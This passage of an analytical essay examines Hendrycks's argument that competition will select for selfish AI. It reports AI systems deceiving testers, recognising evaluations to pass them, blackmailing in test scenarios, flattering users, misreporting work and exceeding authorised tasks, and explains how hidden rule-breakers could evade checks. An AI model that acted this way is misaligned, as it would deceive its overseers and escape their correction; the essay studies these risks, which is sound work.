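An AI that values music could compete as hard as possible now so that it can have more music later. In the meantime it would copy itself as fast as an AI that cared only about copying, so selection would favor neither. Fitness convergence therefore requires that other values reduce an AI's fitness in nearly every round, and that competition never ease enough for any AI to pursue them without being outcompeted. Hendrycks thinks this is conceivable but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

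### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for a remarkable range of things. Hendrycks's examples include:

- an AI that pretends to share our goals until it is powerful enough to drop the pretence
- an AI that people can't bear to switch off because it is charming, or imitates a dead relative
- an AI that helps researchers build better AIs that happen to be harder to understand
- an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, perhaps without knowing what a human is

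Unlike the first of these, which is planning against us, the last is doing what its owner bought it for. Power looms also displaced handloom weavers, but people didn't call the looms selfish.

In one place Hendrycks defines selfish organisms as those that tend to increase the propagation of their own information. By that definition, every successful product is selfish, even a pocket calculator. Elsewhere, and in his slides, he adds that they do so at the expense of others, which excludes some products but not the loom. But his introduction describes selfish AIs as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a much stronger claim than either definition.

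The argument can seem to prove more than it does if a reader accepts the premise in a weak sense of "selfish" and the conclusion in a stronger one. If "selfish" only means good at spreading, the first premise is close to a truism, and the conclusion is that future AIs will be the kind that spread. If it means hostile or indifferent to people, the conclusion is frightening, but the examples of automation don't support it.

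Hendrycks has a reasonable defence, which is that AIs could harm people without being hostile to them. If AIs take over one job after another, people could end up with little money or influence even if no AI wished them ill, and he does say that evolutionary forces would "erode" us. This worry is coherent, but it depends on who owns the AIs and how the owners share the proceeds, and the word "selfish" draws attention away from both.

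### "Whatever goals we set for it"

Many AI researchers thought evolution was a reason not to worry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that AIs have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. LeCun says that an AI's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", in a passage Boudry quotes in *The Selfish Machine*. He later wrote on Twitter that intelligence and dominance are independent, so humans will remain the "apex species", as *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* recounts.

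LeCun is right that a clever machine needn't want power. Chess programs have been better than us at chess for decades without pursuing any goal outside it. LeCun and Hendrycks both assume that natural selection gave animals their drives, but Hendrycks denies that AIs will stay outside that process. If competition determines which AIs people keep, AIs are starting to go through the selection that LeCun says they missed.

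Hendrycks also says a drive is unnecessary because selection acts on behaviour, as the liver fluke shows. Pilgrim and colleagues' population of agents came to save tokens even though the agents had no drive to do so.

That answers LeCun's claim that AIs are safe because they didn't evolve, but it doesn't show that selection will favour dominance. The token market produced agents that said very little, and people might equally select obedient AIs, as breeders selected docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich, who think Hendrycks's argument is "not compelling as it stands", argue this point in detail.

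### Two kinds of AI risk, and the older visions

In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts his account with a more familiar one, in which developers give a powerful AI a flawed goal, or it picks up an unintended one during training, and it pursues that goal to the extreme. The standard example is Bostrom's AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. In this familiar account, the outcome depends on one AI in one leading laboratory, and a complete technical solution would make us safe.

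Hendrycks expects there to be many AIs, which will gradually push humans aside. He thinks some misalignment is inevitable because selection never stops, but that a little of it needn't be fatal. It also wouldn't be enough for one laboratory to solve the problem, because others would build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete the good ones. He wants a mixture of technical and social measures rather than one airtight solution.

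Hendrycks claims his account is more robust because some selection is guaranteed, whereas the familiar account depends on a particular flaw in training. But as with car designs, the guaranteed selection could be very weak. He also argues that a paperclip maximiser would do badly against AIs without such a senseless obsession. That would be true if it had competitors of similar strength, but people who fear a single runaway AI think it might not have any. Hendrycks's only reason for expecting many competitors is that gradual progress seems more likely.

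The two accounts fit together better than he suggests. In the illustration, 10% of the agents started as rule-breakers. Selection could spread them, but their origin needs another explanation, and faulty training is an obvious one. A laboratory that made fewer mistakes would start with fewer rule-breakers. But if the rule-breakers kept a 20% advantage and nobody corrected them, starting at 1% instead of 10% would delay their majority by only 13 generations.

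Hendrycks says more than Butler or Moravec about what the machines that prevail would be like. Butler left their aims unexplained, and Moravec expected selection to favour decency. Hendrycks argues that the competition driving AI development also shapes how AIs behave towards us, usually for the worse. Selection can begin as soon as people copy some agents more than others, so his argument doesn't require machines to reproduce without our help or to reach human intelligence by a particular date.

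## Firms and states as the selectors

Most of the people who decide which AI agents to copy work for companies or governments. Hendrycks's argument therefore involves two levels of competition. Firms compete for customers and states for power, while AI systems compete to be adopted by these organisations. The argument works only if organisations do better when their AI systems have traits that harm people.

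Competition among firms gives an AI's owner some protection from the AI, but outsiders get much less unless they find out that the AI is harming them and can go elsewhere. Suppose a chain of garages uses an AI agent to order parts. If the agent flatters the managers and exaggerates its savings, they may keep it for a while, but the chain will lose money to rivals with a more honest agent. If the agent is instead good at persuading drivers to pay for repairs they don't need, the chain gains and other garages copy it.

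### Delegation and oversight

In Time magazine, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive who has an AI draft emails and suggest purchases. The AI does this better than the staff, so the executive lets it run the inbox and then spend the company's money. The executive checks its work carefully at first, but only occasionally after months without an error. The executive starts setting open-ended goals, such as designing the next product, and notices that more cautious competitors are falling behind. Eventually the executive runs the company in name only. In his paper, Hendrycks adds that companies may let AIs hire and fire people and control other AIs.

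The first step is ordinary cost-cutting, and Hendrycks compares a firm that refuses it to a clothing company that insists on manual looms. Whether months without an error justify the reduction in checking depends on how bad the rare errors would be.

Suppose a firm uses an AI to make 12,000 payments a year, and checking them all costs $60,000. On average, one payment in 100,000 contains a mistake that costs $1 million unless someone catches it. Without checks, the firm loses an average of $120,000 a year, so the checks are worth paying for. But in any given year, about 89% of the firms that don't check will avoid such a mistake and end up $60,000 better off than a careful rival. Over ten years, about 70% of the firms that never check will have at least one. If investors and managers judge firms by annual results, they will usually reward the careless ones. A firm also can't lose more than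 it owns, so other people bear part of the cost of a very large mistake.

Firms may also loosen the restrictions on their agents, like the company in Hendrycks's story that tells its agent not to get caught. In another version, the agent is allowed to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. If a crime earns $1 million and the fine is $5 million, breaking the law is profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. A government can therefore reduce the advantage of a weakly restricted agent with larger fines or more inspectors.

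Hendrycks's best existing example is the recommendation algorithm. Social media companies keep the algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the rest. He says platforms that refuse to use addictive methods lose to those that use them, though he doesn't name one that failed for this reason. Here both competitions favour the same trait, because advertisers pay for attention whether or not users are glad they gave it.

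### A 10% risk of losing control

In Hendrycks's military example, leaders estimate that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. If they hold back while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war. He argues that rational leaders might take the risk, since countries at war often believe they are fighting for survival.

Whether countries should delegate to AI in war depends on how bad losing control would be compared with losing the war. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning if both delegate or if neither does, their risks of losing control are independent, and a loss of control by either side harms both equally. A country whose enemy has already delegated should do the same if losing control is less than 5.5 times as bad as defeat. But both countries would be better off if neither delegated, provided losing control is more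 than half as bad as defeat. If leaders on both sides think it is two or three times as bad, both will therefore delegate and end up worse off than if neither had.

Hendrycks says the outcome could be human extinction. Most people would presumably consider that far more than 5.5 times as bad as losing a war, so leaders who took the 10% estimate seriously should refuse. The example is more convincing if the leaders expect a smaller disaster or don't believe the estimate.

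Leaders who misjudge the enemy can also start a race, because they wrongly believe that restraint means defeat. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead.

Butler had already said that people who use inferior machines lose out, and Moravec had said the same of nations that give up technology, but both used competition mainly to explain why people keep building better machines. Hendrycks adds that competition also affects how closely people watch the machines and which restrictions they remove. This claim needs more evidence than the older arguments, because firms obviously prefer cheaper machines, but it is less clear that they prefer more dangerous ones.

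### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides some evidence. Former leaders of OpenAI founded the company in 2021. Its 2023 safety policy made an unusual promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It explained that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

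This is very close to what Hendrycks predicted. But Anthropic changed its policy because it expected that a careless rival might beat it, and it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The evidence that competition caused the change is therefore mostly Anthropic's own explanation, and a company that breaks a promise has an interest in saying it had little choice.

The new policy is weaker in some ways, but it requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a plan for improving its safeguards. It also includes some commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Even without the promise, Anthropic halted some of its riskier work later in 2026, as did OpenAI.

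This change shows that a developer can weaken a commitment because of its rivals. The larger gap, as evidence for Hendrycks's argument, is that it doesn't show that Claude became more selfish as a result.

### The Pentagon drops Claude

Three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic lost an important customer, the Pentagon, because it would not give up two other restrictions. The contract was worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Anthropic insisted that the military could not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.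 Fortune (2026) reported that the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have more safeguards than Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The deal is therefore not clear evidence that a less scrupulous supplier replaced a more scrupulous one. Altman said that the Pentagon already agreed with these principles, and a buyer may find it easier to accept limits it says it already follows than to let a supplier impose them.

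In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. If she was right, politics had more to do with the designation than military competition did. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary.

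Under that ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but Anthropic isn't barred from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. A state isn't always a single selector. Hendrycks notes that in 2010 one American agency was urging people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat.

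The appeals ruling is the part of the dispute that most resembles Hendrycks's mechanism, because it lets a military reject a supplier for building restrictions into its AI. But these restrictions limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and an AI without them is more obedient to its user, which is nearly the opposite of escaping human control. The restriction on autonomous weapons is different, because a military that drops it can hand over to an AI the kind of decision in Hendrycks's example. Anthropic refused to give up either restriction.

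### When customers and regulators punish unsafe AI

Anthropic's refusal seems to have won it customers. By the company's count, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude the following week, and Fortune reported that Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. But these people were rewarding a public stand, and they had no easy way to tell whether Claude itself was safer than its rivals. One week of downloads is also weak evidence of what they will buy in a year.

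Regulators have sometimes done more. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and expanded. This was strong selection against an AI system that seemed unsafe and a company that regulators thought had misled them.

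Hendrycks supplies another counterexample when he recommends regulating AI like aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades, under a regulator that has to approve each new aircraft design. This suggests that competition needn't erode safety when companies can't sell unsafe products.

Insurers can have a similar effect. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine boilers before it would insure them. Insurers might do the same for AI agents that make payments or drive cars, because they will soon have enough claims to price the risk. They will find it much harder to price the risk of humanity losing control of AI, because there are no past claims.

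Safety rules can also spread by imitation. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's provided a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In Hendrycks's terms, these policies were fit because others copied them, even though Anthropic later dropped the best-known promise in its own policy.

Boilers and driverless cars cause harm that people notice quickly and can trace to its source. The recommendation algorithms Hendrycks discusses are harder to police because their harm builds up slowly and users partly choose it. His argument is therefore most plausible for harms that take years to appear and fall on people other than the AI's owner.

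### Losing control to obedient machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe this kind of slow harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms pay workers, who have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to shoot. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, these institutions could carry on without people, and voting or boycotts might no longer be enough to steer them.

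Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same pressure to replace people as Hendrycks does, but add that minimum wage laws and social security contributions apply to human workers and not to AI. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

Some solutions would move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, as Moravec proposed. People would keep their spending power, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and is still one.

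In this account, people as a whole could lose influence even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked and none was selfish in the sense of scheming or breaking rules. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on competition among institutions, but not on Hendrycks's further claim that this competition favours harmful traits in AI. That makes it less vulnerable to Cowen's objection that people will choose assistants that please them, because such assistants could still put everyone out of work.

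Their argument requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while mines or hospitals still needed human workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power. But good wages while AI was taking over wouldn't prove that people were safe. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do them all.

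Retired people are a more encouraging example. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them, which suggests that voting gives people some influence even without a job. It is less clear how much influence voting would give them if AI also replaced the officials who count the votes and the police who enforce the result.

### Selection or incentives

Kulveit and colleagues explain most of this with incentives, which raises the question of what the theory of natural selection adds. Anthropic's executives didn't need to know anything about natural selection to see that rivals might overtake them.

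Selection can spread a profitable practice even if nobody knows that it is profitable. The economist Armen Alchian made this point about firms in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. The travellers who got far would all be on that road, although none of them had known to take it. In the same way, some firms might stop checking their AI out of laziness, and if those firms grew and others copied them, the practice would spread.

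Selection can also spread traits that nobody wanted. A firm that copies its most profitable agent also copies the agent's other traits, including any the firm never tested for. Hendrycks thus gives a reason to expect some behavior that an AI's owners don't want, whereas an account based only on incentives would lead us to expect AI that does what they want.

Selection needs a reasonably large population and frequent failures. Only a few companies build the most capable AI, and none of the leading ones has gone bankrupt because it was too careful. There are about 200 states, and they seldom disappear. For these companies and states, fear of losing probably matters much more than selection. The conditions for selection are better met among the many thousands of businesses that use AI agents, and among the agents themselves, which businesses can replace in an afternoon.

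Kulveit and colleagues do apply selection to culture. Harmful customs and ideologies have always needed human hosts, so a community that followed a ruinous one tended to lose to its neighbours. Here, competition between groups protected people, but that protection would weaken if AIs could sustain an idea without human hosts.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney has done little harm, but it spread even though AI companies had no incentive to copy it, and they now usually try to suppress it.

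## Deception as a trait that selection favours

Deception matters much more in Hendrycks's argument than in the older ones. Butler's machines serve so that they may rule, but they do exactly what their owners expect. Moravec thought software parasites would be a nuisance in a mostly honest economy. Both men's arguments require only that machines be better than us. Hendrycks also has to explain why people who dislike selfish AI agents would keep copying them. His main answer is that people often won't see the selfishness, and a company can only suppress behaviour that it notices.

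In the earlier example of the Price equation, rule-breaking agents die out if developers correct 20% of their copies. If the agents hide their rule-breaking and this cuts the share corrected to 10%, they settle at 40% of the population.

Training can teach a single model to deceive, or deceptive models can become more common because people copy them more. Hendrycks gives examples of both processes from outside AI. In a story from Paris in 1908, people gave a dog a steak for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine, and it went on rescuing children until people realised it was pushing them in. The dog learned this in its own lifetime. The killdeer, an American plover, pretends to be injured to draw predators away from its nest, a behaviour that presumably spread by natural selection because killdeer that did this left more descendants. An AI company could make one model deceptive by training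 it badly, as people did with the dog, even if nobody ever copied the model.

### What an emissions test rewards

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests, so the cars met American limits in the laboratory but not on the road. Hendrycks says the government was rewarding cars that passed a test when it thought it was rewarding low emissions. He makes the same complaint about school exams, which can reward cheating instead of learning, and about elections. George H. W. Bush won the presidency in 1988 after promising no new taxes, and then raised taxes.

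Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose, but selection by the emissions test helped it spread. Volkswagen put it in about 11 million cars worldwide, many of which it could not legally have sold otherwise. The fraud began to be exposed when researchers at West Virginia University measured some of the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Voters also had another chance to judge Bush, and did not re-elect him in 1992. Deception that passes one test may fail a different one, or even the same one if the people running it remember the earlier deception.

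Suppose a company has 1,000 AI agents, 100 of which break rules, and ten of those 100 can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The test catches the other 90, and removing them cuts the share of rule-breakers from 10% to about 1%. But every remaining rule-breaker can recognise the test, so repeating it catches nobody, and the company may conclude that none are left. If each of the ten still leaves 1.2 copies for every one that an honest agent leaves, their descendants will become the majority in the 25th generation.

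### Boehm's hidden predators

Hendrycks argues that punishment has the same weakness. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, sometimes severely, without removing either from the gene pool. Boehm argued that this is because people with predatory tendencies usually restrain themselves when they might get caught, so they survive and pass the tendencies on, with what he called their "poison sacs" intact. Punishment selects much more strongly against people who misbehave when they are likely to be caught than against those who would misbehave if they could get away with it.

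The same could happen with adaptable AI agents. At first, most might be unable to conceal anything, but people would be less likely to switch off the few that could, so concealment would become more common.

Boehm's theory also gives some reason for hope. He thought punishment gave humans consciences, because people who felt bound by the rules were less likely to break them and be punished. Hendrycks accepts this and proposes an artificial conscience for AI systems. On this account, punishment produced both people who cheat when nobody is looking and people who return money that nobody has missed. We can't tell from human history which kind AI agents would mostly resemble.

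Developers also have some advantages over a band of hunter-gatherers. They can put the same agent in the same situation thousands of times, and if it misbehaves they can delete every copy they control.

### Recognising a test

In 2023 Hendrycks thought it "conceivable" that an AI agent could learn to detect when people were testing it. His closest example was Cicero, Meta's AI for the board game Diplomacy, which cooperated with human players and then betrayed them. Diplomacy players expect betrayal, so this was evidence that an AI could betray people in the game, but not of how AI systems behave outside it.

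Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models to tell them apart. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models each did better than their predecessors.

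In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models think about being tested when nobody asks them about it. They used Olmo 3 32B, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. They gave each version 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and collected three answers to each prompt. Another AI system then graded the answers for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

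The grader found some sign in 0.9% of answers from the earliest version and 6.1% from the final one, but almost all the signs in the final version were weak or ambiguous. Clear signs fell from about 16 answers in 3,000 to four.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six models and found in each one patterns of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. These patterns were almost unrelated to whether the model wrote about a test. Developers who search a model's answers for remarks about testing may therefore miss much of what it has detected.

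Training seems to increase such remarks. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared the final version of the same model with a successor that differed only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The successor mentioned being in a test about twice as often. They warn that this may not hold for the most advanced models, whose makers train them quite differently.

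### Two deceptive acts in 52,000

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the company gave the model about 52,000 prompts from invented scenarios in which it could, for example, blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, or frame a user for a serious crime. Earlier Claude models had consistently acted unethically in these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice. But it was also much more likely to consider that it might be in a test, and Anthropic admitted that this made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. Li and colleagues cite the same system card for a rise in remarks about being tested from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

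Anthropic's researchers then tried suppressing the internal activity they associated with artificial-looking scenarios. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model behaved worse in some cases, but still at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests may therefore explain some, perhaps even most, of its improvement over those models, but its underlying behaviour doesn't seem to be worse than theirs. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more remarks about testing than in prior models but "only modest behavioral effects".

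A model that broke rules whenever it thought a situation was real would have to be extremely good at recognising tests to match Sonnet 4.5's record. If it failed to recognise 1% of them, it would break rules in about 520 of 52,000 tests. A model that misbehaved very rarely could match the record without recognising tests at all. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw at random in about one of every million requests for code. There is only a 5% chance that this model would do so at all in 52,000 trials, but it would do so about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

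These experiments on Olmo and Claude examine how training affects one model or its immediate successor. They don't show deceptive models spreading. A model can also recognise a test without being deceptive, just as a student who knows he is sitting an exam can still answer honestly.

Selection would occur if companies used safety scores to decide which models to release. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite earlier work that found that newer open models mention testing more often and that this inflates their safety scores. A company that released its best-scoring candidate might then be choosing the model best at recognising tests. Some evaluators already distrust the scores. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on one leading model because the model talked so often about being in a test.

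### Trivers and the sincere liar

Hendrycks thinks it would help if developers could read an AI's beliefs and ensure that it reported them truthfully, because they could then ask about its plans. But he doubts that this would be enough, for a reason he takes from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers. Trivers argued that humans evolved to deceive themselves because it made them better at deceiving others. Liars often give themselves away by fidgeting or speaking in a higher voice, and people have learned to notice these signs, but someone who believes his own story doesn't show them.

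Hendrycks's evidence includes a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. At least 44 in every 100 must have been wrong, though they presumably believed their answers. This shows that people can sincerely overrate themselves, but not that this tendency evolved as a way to deceive others. Academics may overrate themselves just because they know their own work better than their colleagues' work.

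An AI population could become sincerely mistaken without anything like human vanity. If developers discard every agent that knowingly conceals a harmful plan, they will still keep any that honestly judge harmful plans to be safe. When the developers ask such an agent whether it is working for the good of humans, it will say yes and pass. The honesty check would then select for a false belief. Hendrycks offers this as a possible way for deception to spread by selection, but gives no example from AI.

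Hendrycks's worry about self-deception conflicts somewhat with his worry about agents that recognise tests. An agent that plans to behave well until testing is over has to know that people would object to what it will do afterwards, and a good honesty check would detect that knowledge. If an agent doesn't know its plans are harmful, it has no reason to hide them, so ordinary tests should catch it. To pass both kinds of test, an agent would need the knowledge to affect its behaviour without being detectable by the honesty check.

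Trivers thought the human mind deceives itself by keeping the truth in the unconscious. Heidari and colleagues found a gap between models' internal activity and their answers, which makes self-deception in AI less far-fetched, although models leave many things unsaid without deceiving themselves.

False beliefs also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that overestimates the safety of its bridges will build some that fall down, and its owner will probably replace it. Self-deception is more likely to last where mistakes are slow to appear or harm other people. Developers can also limit it by asking narrower questions. An agent has much more room to fool itself about whether a plan is good for humanity than about whether the plan sends money to an unauthorised account.

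### Flattery in GPT-4o

Hendrycks also expected AI systems to mislead people by agreeing with them. People who try to reward a model for right answers can only reward the answers they think are right. When they are misinformed, a model does better by repeating their mistakes, and it may learn to leave out important but unwelcome facts.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

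Before its release, the update nevertheless generally scored well, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery then and decided to trust the users. It began releasing the update on 24 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

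One model learned the flattery in training, but OpenAI's decision to launch that model was also selection. Instead of keeping the previous version, OpenAI chose the flattering one for a service with 500 million weekly users because the people who tried it liked it. Cowen had expected customers to protect themselves by copying the AIs that please them, but here their preference helped spread the flattery, at least for a few days.

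Selection then began to work against flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised to change how it trains its models. It later said it would also add tests for flattery and block launches over such problems even when users' ratings looked good. Flattery is fairly easy to select against once people start looking for it, because it appears in ordinary conversations that anyone can post online.

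GPT-4o itself was harder to remove than its April update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. The version they wanted back did not include the April update, and they may have missed its warmth or writing style more than its flattery, so the episode is weak evidence that deception spreads. It better supports Hendrycks's prediction that people will be reluctant to switch off an AI they are attached to.

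### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision the following year, announcing on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

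Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in other ways. It was more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the job is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits. One possible explanation is that training that rewards finished work also rewards claiming the work is finished, but OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

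Whatever the cause, the deception arose in one model during its development and did not spread from other models because people had copied them more. OpenAI selected against deception when it shelved the model, which it had intended to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. This counts against any simple claim that competition forces companies to release whatever is most capable. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure, because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

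The selection may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. Those models may inherit the deception if it came from the base model. If it came from later stages of training, OpenAI can remove it by redoing those stages.

OpenAI could act only because its tests exposed the deception. The company presumably compared the model's reports with a record of its actions, which makes testers much harder to deceive than if they just ask the model whether it is honest. A model that recognised the test and reported accurately until its release would still have passed. The company would then have to catch it in ordinary use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with Volkswagen's cars.

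## Proposals to weaken or redirect selection

People had proposed remedies long before 2023. Butler's letter called for destroying every machine. Moravec wanted to tax robot companies and build the law into them. Bostrom thought that only a single authority over everyone could reliably stop competition from eliminating what we value.

Hendrycks proposes a larger number of more modest measures and says that none would be enough alone. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but light can't get through the stack if the holes are in different places. The measures act on different Lewontin conditions, and each needs somebody to enforce it:

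| Proposal | Condition it acts on | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Train AIs to weigh many people's values | Variation: developers produce fewer dangerous agents | Each developer |
| Give AIs a conscience that blocks harmful actions | Variation, and retention if successors inherit the conscience | Each developer, and anyone who later modifies the agent |
| Inspect AIs' internal workings | Fitness if people delete the agents that fail, retention if they retrain them | Developers or outside inspectors |
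| Form an AI Leviathan | Fitness: trying to dominate stops paying | The member AIs, with human help |
| Approve AIs before release, like aircraft | Fitness: companies can't sell unapproved designs | National regulators |
| Give AIs no legal rights for several decades | Fitness: people stay free to delete AIs | Legislatures and courts |
| Cooperate to end competitive pressure | Fitness: harmful traits bring less advantage | Governments, which would have to police each other |

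### A simulated parliament

A careless training objective can reward the wrong thing, as the emissions test did with Volkswagen. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game in which boats scored points for hitting targets along the course. The AI circled through the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still outscored agents that followed the course.

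He also worries that objectives could cause harm even when AIs achieve them. An AI that is as helpful as possible might leave people unable to manage without it, much as some people can no longer find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps. An AI trained on the common values of the 1960s would have preserved that decade's prejudices, and he expects today's values to have serious flaws too.

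He suggests a "moral parliament". Developers would give each moral theory a share of delegates that matches how likely people think it is to be true. The AI would simulate the delegates' negotiations and follow their vote. For example, utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, might have 40% of the seats, and Kantians and virtue ethicists 30% each. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with digital minds that need fewer resources. The Kantians would strongly object to killing us but care less about how well we live. The two groups could agree to keep humans and make our lives as good as possible.

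That deal depends on the distribution of seats. With 51% of them, the utilitarians could win a simple majority vote without a deal, so whoever assigns the seats has a lot of power. A parliament also does little to help an AI spread. Someone who wants an advertising campaign may prefer an AI that doesn't debate whether the campaign is ethical, so a developer who installs a parliament may lose that customer.

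### A conscience, and AIs that inspect other AIs

An artificial conscience would be a separate module that examines each action an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. Hendrycks and others tested one in 2021 on agents playing text adventure games, and the agents behaved better without scoring worse. A conscience could block immoral actions by an agent that was only pretending to be good, provided the agent couldn't disable it.

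If every agent had an equally strict conscience, harmful plans would bring no advantage because no agent could carry them out. But some consciences would be laxer than others, and agents with laxer ones would have more options. Developers would have to keep the conscience equally strict across generations, or selection would start to weaken it.

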